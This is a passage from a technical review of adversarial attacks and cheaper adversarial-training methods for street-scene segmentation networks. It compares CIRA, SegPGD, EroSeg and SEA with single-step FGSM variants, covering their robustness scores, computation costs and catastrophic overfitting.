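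CIRA draws a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature the backbone outputs. It then alters the image to maximize the cosine similarity between the features and this list, which depends on the angle between them and not on their magnitudes. If the features move far enough towards this meaningless target, the head should no longer be able to recover the right labels. The attack does not use those labels, so pixels that are already wrong cannot dominate its gradient.

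Halmosi and Jelasity chose a random target because it worked best in their early tests. They also argue that a random direction in such a high-dimensional space is almost certain to be far from the features of any image. That argument is strongest for vectors that mix positive and negative numbers, but their target contains only positive ones.

Halmosi and Jelasity call CIRA very efficient but do not measure the saving. Going by the layer sizes of the standard PSPNet, one large layer in the head takes about 19 million multiplications at each position of the feature grid, and the whole ResNet-50 backbone takes about 25 million. Leaving out the head would therefore cut the arithmetic in an attack step by roughly 40%. By the two-thirds rule, three such steps on every image would bring training to about 2.2 times the ordinary computation, compared with 3 times for PGD-3. The saving would be smaller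 for a network with a smaller head.

Nobody has shown that this saving survives in training. For their robust models, Halmosi and Jelasity used a variant, CIRA+, whose loss gives equal weight to the cosine similarity and to the cross-entropy of the final predictions. CIRA+ needs the head for every step, so it is no cheaper than PGD. They attacked every training image, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, and obtained these mIoU scores on Cityscapes with PSPNet:

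| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD-120 | CIRA, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Lowest score per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.60 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 42.47 | 11.32 | 35.09 | 13.79 | 10.13 |
| CIRA+, 3 steps | 54.88 | 11.04 | 25.66 | 12.27 | 9.60 |
| CIRA+, 2 steps | 57.53 | 6.43 | 19.41 | 9.91 | 5.15 |

The last column shows the average result under the most damaging attack for each image. By that measure, three-step CIRA+ training was about as robust as three-step PGD training, and its clean performance was 12 points higher for the same number of passes per image.

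Plain CIRA looks much less promising. It brings an ordinary network down to 0.99, but it only lowers the PGD-trained network from 42.47 to 35.09, while PGD-120 lowers the same network to 11.32. Because the network becomes more robust during adversarial training, CIRA would probably become too weak as training progresses. Training one network with three CIRA steps and another with two PGD steps would test this directly, since the two take similar amounts of computation.

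The CIRA+ results also show that using fewer attack steps can reduce computation per epoch but increase it over a whole run. Halmosi and Jelasity kept the version of each network that scored best during validation, which came from epoch 469 for three-step CIRA+ and epoch 1,103 for two-step CIRA+. Three-step training takes four passes per image and two-step training takes three, so reaching those epochs took as much computation as about 1,900 and 3,300 ordinary epochs, respectively. The two-step network was also about half as robust. These are single runs, and an earlier version of the two-step network might have scored almost as well.

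### Stronger losses that did not improve training

Croce and colleagues addressed the dominance problem by changing the loss function. One of their losses, the masked cross-entropy, excludes misclassified pixels, which is equivalent to fixing SegPGD's λ at zero. A balanced version, aimed at mIoU, gives more weight to classes that cover few pixels.

Their other loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as *p* approaches zero. Under the formula in their proof, pixel A from the earlier example, with *p* = 0.90, has a strength of 0.034, and pixel B, with *p* = 0.05, has a strength of 0.072. Pixel B's strength is about twice pixel A's, compared with nearly ten times under cross-entropy. If pixel B's probability fell to 0.01, its strength would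 drop to 0.023 and pixel A would have more influence. A pixel's influence on the attack therefore fades gradually, with no sharp cutoff between correctly and incorrectly classified pixels.

These losses make attacks much stronger. Croce and colleagues ran each attack for 300 steps on a robust PASCAL VOC network with a perturbation limit of 12/255. SegPGD left 45.3% of the pixels correctly classified, compared with 38.6% for the Jensen–Shannon loss and 31.5% for the masked loss. They also used an improved version of PGD that starts with a larger perturbation limit and then reduces it, which may explain part of the difference.

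When they used the same losses in adversarial training, they saw no improvement over plain cross-entropy. They give no scores for these trials, and their training experiments were on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K (a varied collection of labelled scenes), neither of which is a driving dataset. They had expected this result for the Jensen–Shannon loss, because its gradient is almost zero on pixels that are confidently wrong. An attack can ignore those pixels, but training has to correct them.

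This explanation is convincing if the loss also drives the weight updates. It does not explain why the loss would fail when used only to make the adversarial examples, with cross-entropy for the updates, as in SegPGD training. The number of steps may matter, because Croce and colleagues compared the attacks at 300 steps but trained with two or five. The strongest attack after 300 steps may not be the strongest after five, particularly if it starts with pixels whose predictions are hard to change. The step count clearly mattered for ordinary cross-entropy. With an ordinary backbone and 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC, training with two steps gave almost no robustness, whereas five gave a good deal.

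### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces SegPGD's two weights with a continuous scale. It multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by *p* raised to the power 1 − *q*. At *q* = 1 the factor is 1, and the attack is ordinary PGD. At *q* = −2 the factor is *p*³, which is 0.73 for pixel A in the earlier example and 0.0001 for pixel B. The attack raises *q* steadily from −2 to 1, so it concentrates first on pixels the network classifies correctly with high confidence and ends with plain cross-entropy.

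Matyasko and colleagues compared six attacks on Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, running each for 300 steps. TsallisPGD had the best average rank, but it was slightly weaker than the masked loss on the Cityscapes network trained with DDC-AT at the two larger of the three perturbation limits. They leave its use in adversarial training to future work, so how well it works at three or seven steps is unknown.

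Song and colleagues did train with their new attack, EroSeg, in January 2026. It attacks pixels in nearly the opposite order, starting with those that the network gets right with a confidence below 0.8, many of them near the edges of objects. It raises this threshold to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the first three steps, so that errors spread from uncertain pixels to more confident ones. In their tests on PASCAL VOC, attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect. Starting with the easy pixels may suit a short attack, while a 300-step attack has enough steps to begin with the hard ones.

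EroSeg also gives foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, treating class 0 as the background. That makes sense for PASCAL VOC, but Cityscapes has no such background class, and its class 0 is usually the road. If Song and colleagues kept that numbering, their attack gave the road less weight than every other class.

They retrained two networks with ResNet-50 backbones, using five attacks and a perturbation limit of 8/255. One of the networks was DeepLabv3, another common segmentation network. Besides PGD, SegPGD and EroSeg, they used CosPGD, which weights pixels by cosine similarity, and RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on particular regions and object boundaries. The table shows the networks' Cityscapes mIoU under PGD-20.

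| Training attack | PSPNet, 3 steps | PSPNet, 7 steps | DeepLabv3, 3 steps | DeepLabv3, 7 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 14.13 | 20.70 | 19.19 | 21.92 |
| SegPGD | 15.90 | 15.98 | 16.63 | 20.01 |
| CosPGD | 15.72 | 20.81 | 17.28 | 23.42 |
| RP-PGD | 15.93 | 20.87 | 19.46 | 24.62 |
| EroSeg | 16.42 | 21.39 | 20.99 | 25.41 |

Models trained with SegPGD scored below those trained with plain PGD in three of the four comparisons, which conflicts with the results of Gu and colleagues. The two groups must have used importantly different training procedures, because Song and colleagues' ordinary PSPNet scored 59.23 on unaltered images, while Gu and colleagues' scored 73.98. SegPGD's advantage may depend on details of the training procedure.

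EroSeg had the best result in every column, but seven-step PGD beat three-step EroSeg on both networks. Three-step EroSeg closed 35% of the gap between three-step and seven-step PGD for PSPNet, and 66% for DeepLabv3. In the 2022 experiments, which used a stronger test, SegPGD closed 48% of the corresponding gap. With seven steps, EroSeg improved on PGD by 0.69 points for PSPNet and 3.49 for DeepLabv3.

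These scores may have required more passes than the SegPGD recipe. Song and colleagues' stated objective adds the loss on each original image to the loss on its adversarial version. Taken literally, that needs two training passes per image in addition to the attack, for a total of 5 passes with three attack steps and 9 with seven. This would apply to all five attacks, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

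A more serious weakness is that their tests used no PGD attack longer than PGD-20. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the mIoU of the network trained with three-step PGD fell from 17.30 under PGD-20 to 3.95 under PGD-100, while the seven-step network lost only about two points. EroSeg's lead of one or two points at three steps could therefore grow, shrink or vanish under a longer attack.

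## How can one tell whether a cheaper method still gives robustness?

A robust score is only an upper bound on a network's true robustness. If a network has an mIoU of 25 under PGD-20, a better attack within the same perturbation limit might reduce it to 5. A weak test is especially likely to overestimate the robustness of training methods that use less compute, because many of them train the network on similarly weak attacks.

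### How a weak attack reverses the ranking

DDC-AT, which Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced in 2021, shows how much a weak test can overstate robustness. The method makes half of each batch adversarial and adds branches to the network during training. Halmosi and Jelasity attacked a PSPNet trained this way on Cityscapes and two others trained on ordinary three-step PGD examples. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

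| Training | Adversarial share | Unaltered images | PGD-6 | PGD-120 | CIRA+, 120 steps | Lowest score per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDC-AT | Half | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| PGD, 3 steps | Half | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PGD, 3 steps | All | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 13.79 | 10.13 |

Under PGD-6, DDC-AT looks like the best method and fully adversarial training the worst. Running PGD for 120 steps lowers all three scores, but the fully adversarial network still comes last. The order reverses under CIRA and CIRA+, which target the backbone's features. After 120 steps of CIRA, DDC-AT scores 10.89 and the fully adversarial network 35.09. CIRA+, which also attacks the final predictions, brings both half-adversarial networks close to zero, so a team that tested only with PGD, even for 120 steps, would have chosen a network with almost no robustness.

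In Halmosi and Jelasity's results, the half-adversarial PGD network resists PGD better than the fully adversarial one, although it saw fewer PGD examples in training. They suspect gradient obfuscation, but call this explanation speculative. A network with obfuscated gradients still has adversarial examples near its inputs, but its gradients no longer lead the attack to them.

DDC-AT has some effect at very small perturbation limits. At 0.25/255, the strongest attack that Matyasko and colleagues ran on their DDC-AT network left 62.9% of Cityscapes pixels correctly labelled, compared with 6.5% for an ordinary network. But at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, the DDC-AT network's accuracy fell below 3%.

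### How SEA combines three attacks

Croce and colleagues designed the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) as a standard test for segmentation networks. It attacks each image once with each of three losses: the masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each attack takes 300 steps and adjusts its step size during the run.

The perturbation limit shrinks during each attack. For a final limit of 8/255, the attack takes 90 steps with a limit of 16/255, clips the result to 12/255 for another 90 steps, and clips it again to 8/255 for the last 120. Croce and colleagues added this schedule because attacks with a fixed limit sometimes got stuck. In nearly every case they tried, the schedule did more damage than 300 steps at a fixed limit or three separate runs of 100 steps.

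The balanced loss targets mIoU, which an attack can't optimise directly because the score depends on all the test images together. But a class's IoU can never exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly:

$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \;\le\; \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the classes gives an upper bound on mIoU. The attack lowers that bound by weighting each pixel by one over the number of pixels in its class, so errors in rare classes count for more.

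SEA then keeps the most damaging result for each image. Suppose one attack leaves 10% of the pixels correct in image 1 and 60% in image 2, while another leaves 50% and 20%. Each attack averages 35%, but taking the lower result for each image gives an average of 15%. For mIoU the choice is harder, because switching the attack on one image changes the class totals for the whole dataset. SEA starts with the strongest single attack, goes through the images in random order and switches attacks wherever that lowers the overall mIoU. This usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds and takes very little computation.

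On one of the robust PASCAL VOC networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, SegPGD reduced mIoU to 41.4, the best single SEA attack to 38.4, and the full ensemble to 34.6. The results varied little between random seeds. Croce and colleagues found that increasing the steps from 50 to 300 made the attacks much stronger, but using 500 lowered the scores by only about another 0.1 points.

### What a thorough test costs on Cityscapes

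SEA takes 900 steps per image, or 450,000 passes for the 500 Cityscapes validation images. An ordinary training epoch takes 2,975 passes, so one SEA test requires as much computation as about 151 epochs at the same resolution. If an attack step takes two-thirds as much computation as a training step, the figure falls to about 101.

| Test | Steps per image | Passes for 500 images | Equivalent ordinary epochs |
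| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 10,000 | 3.4 |
| PGD-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 17 |
| SEA | 900 | 450,000 | 151 |
| Nine of the ten attacks in the 2024 re-evaluation | Up to 2,500 | 1,250,000 | 420 |

The last row refers to the tests by Halmosi and colleagues. It assumes the usual 500 steps for the ALMAProx attack and leaves out the PDPGD attack, whose step count they don't report.

Higher resolution can raise these figures considerably. Halmosi and colleagues trained on crops of 449×449 pixels but attacked whole images at 1024×512, which have 2.6 times as many pixels. In their setting, SEA would take as much computation as about 393 ordinary epochs. They trained their Cityscapes networks for 400 epochs, so testing a network once with SEA would take about as much computation as training it without any attack.

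Running three-step PGD on every image takes four passes, so 400 epochs of adversarial training take as much computation as 1,600 ordinary ones. One SEA test adds only about a quarter to that, but testing ten saved versions of the network during training would take nearly two and a half times as much computation as the training itself.

### Half or fully adversarial batches

Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 networks with ten attacks. Earlier work had described some of the networks as robust, and the team had adversarially trained the others themselves. Four of the attacks came from an early version of SEA. Two were the team's own, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, which replace PGD's fixed steps with those of Adam, a common training algorithm. Three others search for the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of error, so their perturbations had to be clipped to the limit of 8/255. One of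 these three, DAG, ran with two step sizes.

The results for PSPNet on Cityscapes depend heavily on the share of adversarial examples in training. The scores under attack use the most damaging of the ten attacks for each image.

| Training | Adversarial share | Passes per image | Pixel accuracy, unaltered | Pixel accuracy, attacked | mIoU, unaltered | mIoU, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
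| Ordinary | None | 1 | 93.09 | 0.00 | 66.28 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 3 steps | Half | 2.5 | 92.52 | 0.03 | 61.85 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | Half | 2.5 | 91.77 | 0.01 | 59.71 | 0.01 |
| PGD, 3 steps | All | 4 | 83.83 | 51.45 | 32.74 | 16.37 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | All | 4 | 83.32 | 69.84 | 31.19 | 20.29 |

DDC-AT kept 0.01% of pixels correct. The half-adversarial PGD network came from Xu and colleagues, so small differences in training might have affected that comparison. But Halmosi and colleagues trained both SegPGD networks themselves and saw the same jump from almost nothing to about 70%. DeepLabv3 gave similar results.

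Both PGD networks used three attack steps. The paper implies the same number for SegPGD by stating that its configuration was identical. Attacking every image instead of half of them raises the computation from 2.5 to 4 passes per image, an increase of 60%, or 50% by the two-thirds rule. Attacking half the images takes less computation, but in these tests the 1.5 passes per image it adds to standard training brought no robustness.

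The low training overheads reported for Cityscapes should be read with this in mind, because the 46% increase that Wiens and Hammer measured and the SegPGD results of Gu and colleagues both come from half-adversarial batches. Halmosi and colleagues did not test Wiens and Hammer's network, or the seven-step networks of Gu and colleagues, which are not public. Those networks might be more robust than the ones tested, but a team planning a three-step run should plan for four passes per image until someone shows that fewer are enough.

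Fully adversarial training also lowered mIoU on unaltered images from 66.28 to 32.74 with PGD and to 31.19 with SegPGD. A network that labelled six of the 19 Cityscapes classes perfectly and missed the other 13 would score 31.6. Pixel accuracy stayed above 83%, which suggests that the network still recognised the classes that cover most of a street scene but no longer recognised many of the others.

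Such a large loss may be avoidable. The fully adversarial networks that Croce and colleagues trained on PASCAL VOC lost much less, but they used half the perturbation limit and, for the best results, a backbone that was already robust. It is also unclear whether every image has to be adversarial. Attacking 75% of them would take 3.25 passes per image. Halmosi and colleagues suggest studying the share of adversarial images, but found that a wider study would take too much computation.

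Scores from different papers need careful comparison because the scoring procedures differ. Gu and colleagues divided each test image into overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions where the tiles overlapped. For unaltered images, they also averaged in the predictions for a mirrored copy, which raises clean performance further. Halmosi and colleagues did neither, which helps explain why their ordinary PSPNet scored 66.28 while Gu and colleagues' scored 73.98. When Halmosi and colleagues followed the original procedures, they could reproduce the published values.

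### Small objects can disappear first

A network can get a respectable mIoU while missing small objects. The usual score adds up each class's pixels over all the images before computing the IoU. If a nearby pedestrian covers 9,900 pixels in one image and a distant one covers 100 in another, a network that labels the first perfectly and misses the second gets a pedestrian IoU of 99%. Computing the IoU separately for each image gives 100% and 0%, which average 50%.

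Halmosi and colleagues calculated scores both by class and by image. On PASCAL VOC, one of the robust networks from Croce and colleagues scored 72.09 by class and 74.07 by image on unaltered images. Under attack, it scored 32.79 by class but only 13.20 by image. In one example, the attacks erased small birds completely from the predicted labels but left much of a large bird intact, which fits the larger drop in the by-image score.

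Background pixels, which make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation set, can also inflate the results. Under attack, the PSPNet trained on batches made up entirely of PGD adversarial examples classified 39.25% of all pixels correctly, but only 8.15% of object pixels.

The evidence on Cityscapes is weaker. Under attack, the two fully adversarial PSPNets scored slightly higher by image than by class (17.64 against 16.37 for the PGD model, and 22.67 against 20.29 for the SegPGD model), so they don't show the gap that revealed the problem on PASCAL VOC. Still, SegPGD raised pixel accuracy under attack by 18 points over PGD but mIoU by only 4, so much of its gain probably came from classes that cover large areas, such as road and buildings.

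A distant pedestrian covers few pixels but may be the one the car still has time to avoid. An attack could make the network miss that person while hardly changing the pixel accuracy or the class-wise mIoU. To check for this, a team could group the pedestrians in the Cityscapes validation images by height in pixels and report how many the network still finds in each group under attack.

### Why recent benchmarks use shorter attacks

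The largest recent comparison is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors in 6,139 evaluations. Cityscapes is one of its four segmentation datasets. It tests the segmentation networks with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, and limits its analysis to 20 steps per attack. Running all three attacks on Cityscapes takes 30,000 passes per network, a fifteenth of the computation SEA requires.

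Almost all the segmentation networks in the benchmark failed completely at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A 20-step attack is enough to show this, since a stronger attack could only lower the scores. The paper also argues that 20 steps are enough to compare networks, which is doubtful for adversarially trained ones, because Gu and colleagues' three-step PGD network lost most of its remaining score between PGD-20 and PGD-100, and DDC-AT kept its misleading lead over the fully adversarial network even under PGD-120.

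Longer attacks would have been hard to run at this scale. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists computation as a limitation, and its team lacked the resources to attack two of the leading detectors at all. The number of attack steps still varies widely in papers from 2026, from 20 with PGD in the tests by Song and colleagues to 300 in the attacks by Matyasko and colleagues.

### A test in two stages

If an attack succeeds, it proves that the network is vulnerable, even if the attack used little compute, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the network is robust. Teams can therefore use a fast attack to reject training methods during development and save the compute-intensive one for the network they intend to report.

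PAdam-Cos would be a good attack for the first stage. It takes 200 steps to push the network's class scores away from the correct labels, as measured by cosine similarity. Halmosi and colleagues tested it on DeepLabv3 with Cityscapes. It reduced the image-wise mIoU of all three half-adversarial networks to 0.64 or less, but left the two fully adversarial ones at 22.58 and 25.40. The choice of attack matters a great deal, because DAG with its smaller step size left DDC-AT at 45.29, close to its clean score of 49.63.

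Fifty images would be enough to distinguish a network that keeps half its pixels correct under attack from one that keeps almost none. The test would take 10,000 passes, equivalent to 3.4 epochs. It should use pixel accuracy, since rare classes may hardly appear in so few images. It could not reliably detect a difference of one or two points. Taking the fifty images from the training set would remove less than 2% of it and keep the validation images for the final test.

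Adding a short attack with a different loss would reduce the risk that one obfuscated gradient hides a failure. TsallisPGD is a reasonable candidate, but Matyasko and colleagues compared it with other attacks only at 300 steps, so a team should first check how well it works at 100 steps.

Two checks can show whether an attack is working. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the score noticeably, the attack was too short. If a much larger perturbation limit fails to bring the accuracy close to zero, the attack is probably relying on misleading gradients. Croce and colleagues used the second check on their own networks.

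For the final test, a team could run SEA and both PAdam attacks on all 500 validation images. That would take 1,300 steps per image, or the equivalent of 218 epochs. The PAdam attacks are worth including because PAdam-CE lowered the score of the fully adversarial SegPGD version of DeepLabv3 to 23.11, while the strongest single SEA attack lowered it to 25.14. All ten attacks together lowered it to 21.82. Ten first-stage checks followed by one final test would take the equivalent of about 252 epochs, compared with 2,185 for running the final test ten times.

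All of these attacks use the network's own gradients, so they could all miss the same weaknesses. The team can also run a transfer attack, which tests the new network on saved perturbations made against another network and takes only one forward computation per image. On ADE20K with a limit of 8/255, Croce and colleagues found that perturbations from another adversarially trained network left 63.1% of the pixels correct, while SEA left 33.3%. If the transferred perturbations had done more damage than SEA, that would have been a strong sign that SEA was overestimating the network's robustness.

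## Can a single attack step replace many?

Adversarial training with FGSM takes two passes per image, compared with four for PGD-3 and eight for PGD-7. For several years researchers saw little use in this saving, because networks trained with FGSM resisted FGSM attacks but not PGD attacks. Since 2019, several groups have trained robust image classifiers with a single step, some of them nearly as robust as those trained with ten. There is much less evidence for street scenes, and it comes mostly from one set of experiments by Wiens and Hammer.

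### Right at both ends, wrong in between

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with plain FGSM and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The finished network labelled 85.18% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts. Its robustness to PGD had collapsed suddenly partway through training, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. Stopping before the collapse gave a robust accuracy of 38.86%, but a clean accuracy of only 71.14%.

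FGSM moves pixel values by the full limit, so the network never trains on a smaller change. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Take the margin of an image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is right when the margin is positive. Suppose that training has bent the margin along the attack direction into the curve 1 − 6*t* + 6*t*², where *t* is the fraction of the full step:

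| Change to each pixel value | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | 1 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 1 |

FGSM takes a single step of 8/255 and lands where the network predicts correctly, so the attack fails. PGD with steps of 2/255 fools the network on its first step and reaches the lowest point on its second.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a classifier trained with a fixed FGSM step and attacked it with steps of other sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Wiens and Hammer found the same kind of dip on Cityscapes. Their PSPNet, trained with FGSM steps of 0.03, scored best under FGSM steps of 0 and 0.03 and worse in between. Catastrophic overfitting therefore affects segmentation of street scenes too.

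Wiens and Hammer blame the fixed step size. Training on original images and on examples at one fixed distance makes the loss low at those two points, but does not train the network to keep it low between them.

### Why the training loss does not reveal the collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved a checkpoint every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so FGSM was no longer finding harmful changes to the images. From then on the network was in effect training on ordinary images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy.

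Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the accuracy under PGD-10. Because the loss was almost flat along this line, its gradient did little to move the weights back towards robustness.

A short PGD attack can also fail to detect the collapse. In the same experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack (PGD-3) rose to 86% while the network was failing under PGD-10. A team that monitors single-step training with PGD-3 could therefore see accuracy rise while the network loses its robustness.

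The steepest part of the collapse took 75 batches. With batches of 16, an epoch on Cityscapes has 186 batches, so a collapse that fast would take less than half an epoch. Checking 50 images with PGD-10 takes 500 passes, or about 8% of the 5,950 passes in an FGSM epoch. One check per epoch would catch a collapse soon after it happened, and the team could return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Free adversarial training

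The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues avoids a separate pass for the attack. It works as follows:

1. Load a batch of images and add the current perturbation.
2. Run one forward and one backward computation, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights, move the perturbation by a full step of ε along the sign of its gradient, and clip it to the limit.
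4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch, usually four or eight times in all, and then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Each weight update takes one pass per image, as in ordinary training. The weights change with every repeat, so the perturbation is always one update out of date. To keep the total computation the same, the program goes through the dataset fewer times. With eight repeats, 12 runs through the images take as many passes as 96 ordinary epochs.

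The method is less of a bargain over a whole training run. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a learning rate that rises and then falls to shorten training:

| Training | Epochs | Passes per image in each epoch | Total passes per image | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.3 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.4 |
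| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.5 |

Free training needed as many passes as PGD-7 because it took eight times as many epochs. The measured times closely match the pass counts. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule shortened free training less than it shortened the other two methods.

Free training might compare better on Cityscapes, where loading the images probably took much of the training time in Wiens and Hammer's runs. With eight repeats, the program would load one batch of 16 crops for every eight weight updates, but the network would see only an eighth as many crops in the same number of updates. Whether the faster loading would make up for the reduced variety is unknown.

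### A random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that the free method works because each attack starts from a perturbation left over from the previous batch. They tried a simpler change to FGSM, first adding a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel value, then taking one step of size α and clipping the result. The attack still takes one pass, so each image needs two, counting the weight update.

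The clipping makes the choice of α important. Suppose the limit is 8/255 and the gradient favours a brighter pixel. With a step of 10/255, any value that starts above −2/255 ends at the limit, which happens 62.5% of the time. The rest end somewhere between 2/255 and 8/255. The same calculation for the other step sizes that Wong and colleagues tried helps to explain their CIFAR-10 results:

| Step size | Values that end at the limit | Smallest final change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
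| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 50% | 0 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| 10/255 | 62.5% | 2/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| 16/255 | 100% | 8/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

A step of 16/255 pushes every value to the limit wherever it starts, and the network again overfits catastrophically. This supports Wong and colleagues' view that the training examples must cover the whole permitted range.

Covering the range does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it can still occur in FGSM with a random start and in free training. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, showed that FGSM with a random start can fail even at small perturbation limits. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46.08% robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 but had none at 10/255. On CIFAR-100 it had already failed at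 8/255, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, at 6/255.

Plain FGSM training held up better on ImageNet. It gave 25.86% robust accuracy at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255, where training with a random start kept 16.49%. The largest safe perturbation therefore varies between datasets, and a team working with street scenes would have to find the limit for its own data.

Goodwin and colleagues tried single-step training from a random start on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, limiting the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. The single-step networks were more accurate than the seven-step ones under small test perturbations but less accurate under large ones. Single-step training was about three times as fast.

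### Stronger noise without clipping

Clipping limits the combined size of the noise and the attack step. If the random start raises a pixel value by 6/255 and the attack adds 8/255, clipping cuts the total from 14/255 to 8/255, so only 2/255, a quarter of the attack step, remains. Stronger noise would leave even less.

De Jorge and colleagues removed this conflict with a method called N-FGSM. It adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes a full attack step of ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the total perturbation. At a limit of 8/255, the noise can change a value by up to 16/255 and the attack by another 8/255, so a training image can differ from the original by three times the limit used in testing. The method treats the noise as ordinary data augmentation (random variation added to the training images) and attacks the resulting image.

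N-FGSM also takes two passes. It reached 48.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 46.08% for a random start with clipping, but clean accuracy fell from 84.05% to 80.58%. Larger attack steps need more noise. With noise of up to ε, robust accuracy was 49.68% at a step of 1.25ε but zero at 1.5ε.

De Jorge and colleagues found that the noise keeps the loss surface smooth, so the gradient at the starting point remains a good guide to the rest of the step. They don't prove that this is why the method works. The default settings also did not suit every case. For example, a wider network on CIFAR-10 needed twice as much noise at a perturbation size of 16/255.

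On a longer training schedule, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%. The network had become much more robust on the training images than on new ones. Cityscapes is small and researchers sometimes train on it for hundreds of epochs, so the same decline is a plausible risk there.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion addressed the changing gradient directly with GradAlign, a method that penalizes differences in direction between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. If the gradients stay aligned within the perturbation limit, one FGSM step should end close to where several smaller steps would.

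GradAlign's penalty is calculated from gradients, so updating the weights means differentiating a gradient, which requires a second round of backpropagation. By de Jorge and colleagues' count, this makes GradAlign take three times as much computation as FGSM, or about six passes per image. PGD-5 takes the same number, and PGD-3 takes four. If a team is considering GradAlign to save computation, it is therefore worth comparing it with short PGD attacks as well as with other single-step methods.

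### What the savings are worth for classifiers

De Jorge and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten random starts. Most methods ran for 30 epochs, so a single-step run, at two passes per epoch, took 60 passes per image. Free training needed 96 epochs at one pass each, or 1.6 times as many passes. The accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs.

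| Training | Total passes per image | Relative cost | Clean accuracy at 8/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 12/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 60 | 1 | 86.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, random start | 60 | 1 | 84.05 | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 60 | 1 | 80.58 | 48.12 | 36.43 | 27.67 |
| PGD-2 | 90 | 1.5 | 81.41 | 49.58 | 38.13 | 9.60 |
| Free | 96 | 1.6 | 78.41 | 46.03 | 22.99 | 0.00 |
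| GradAlign | 180 | 3 | 81.90 | 48.14 | 34.51 | 26.64 |
| PGD-10 | 330 | 5.5 | 80.71 | 51.33 | 39.93 | 32.22 |

De Jorge and colleagues describe PGD-10 as ten times as expensive as N-FGSM, but that leaves out the pass for the weight update.

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, N-FGSM kept 94% of PGD-10's robust accuracy with less than a fifth of the passes. It also matched GradAlign with a third of the passes. PGD-2 had slightly higher robust accuracy than either N-FGSM or GradAlign, and took half as many passes as GradAlign. At 16/255, however, PGD-2's average robust accuracy fell to 9.60%, with large differences between runs, so even a two-step attack can lead to catastrophic overfitting when the limit is large.

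### Newer remedies and early warnings

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on detecting the collapse early and preventing it with little extra computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, a few of which appear before the collapse. Adding a term to the training loss to discourage such examples prevented catastrophic overfitting with negligible extra computation.

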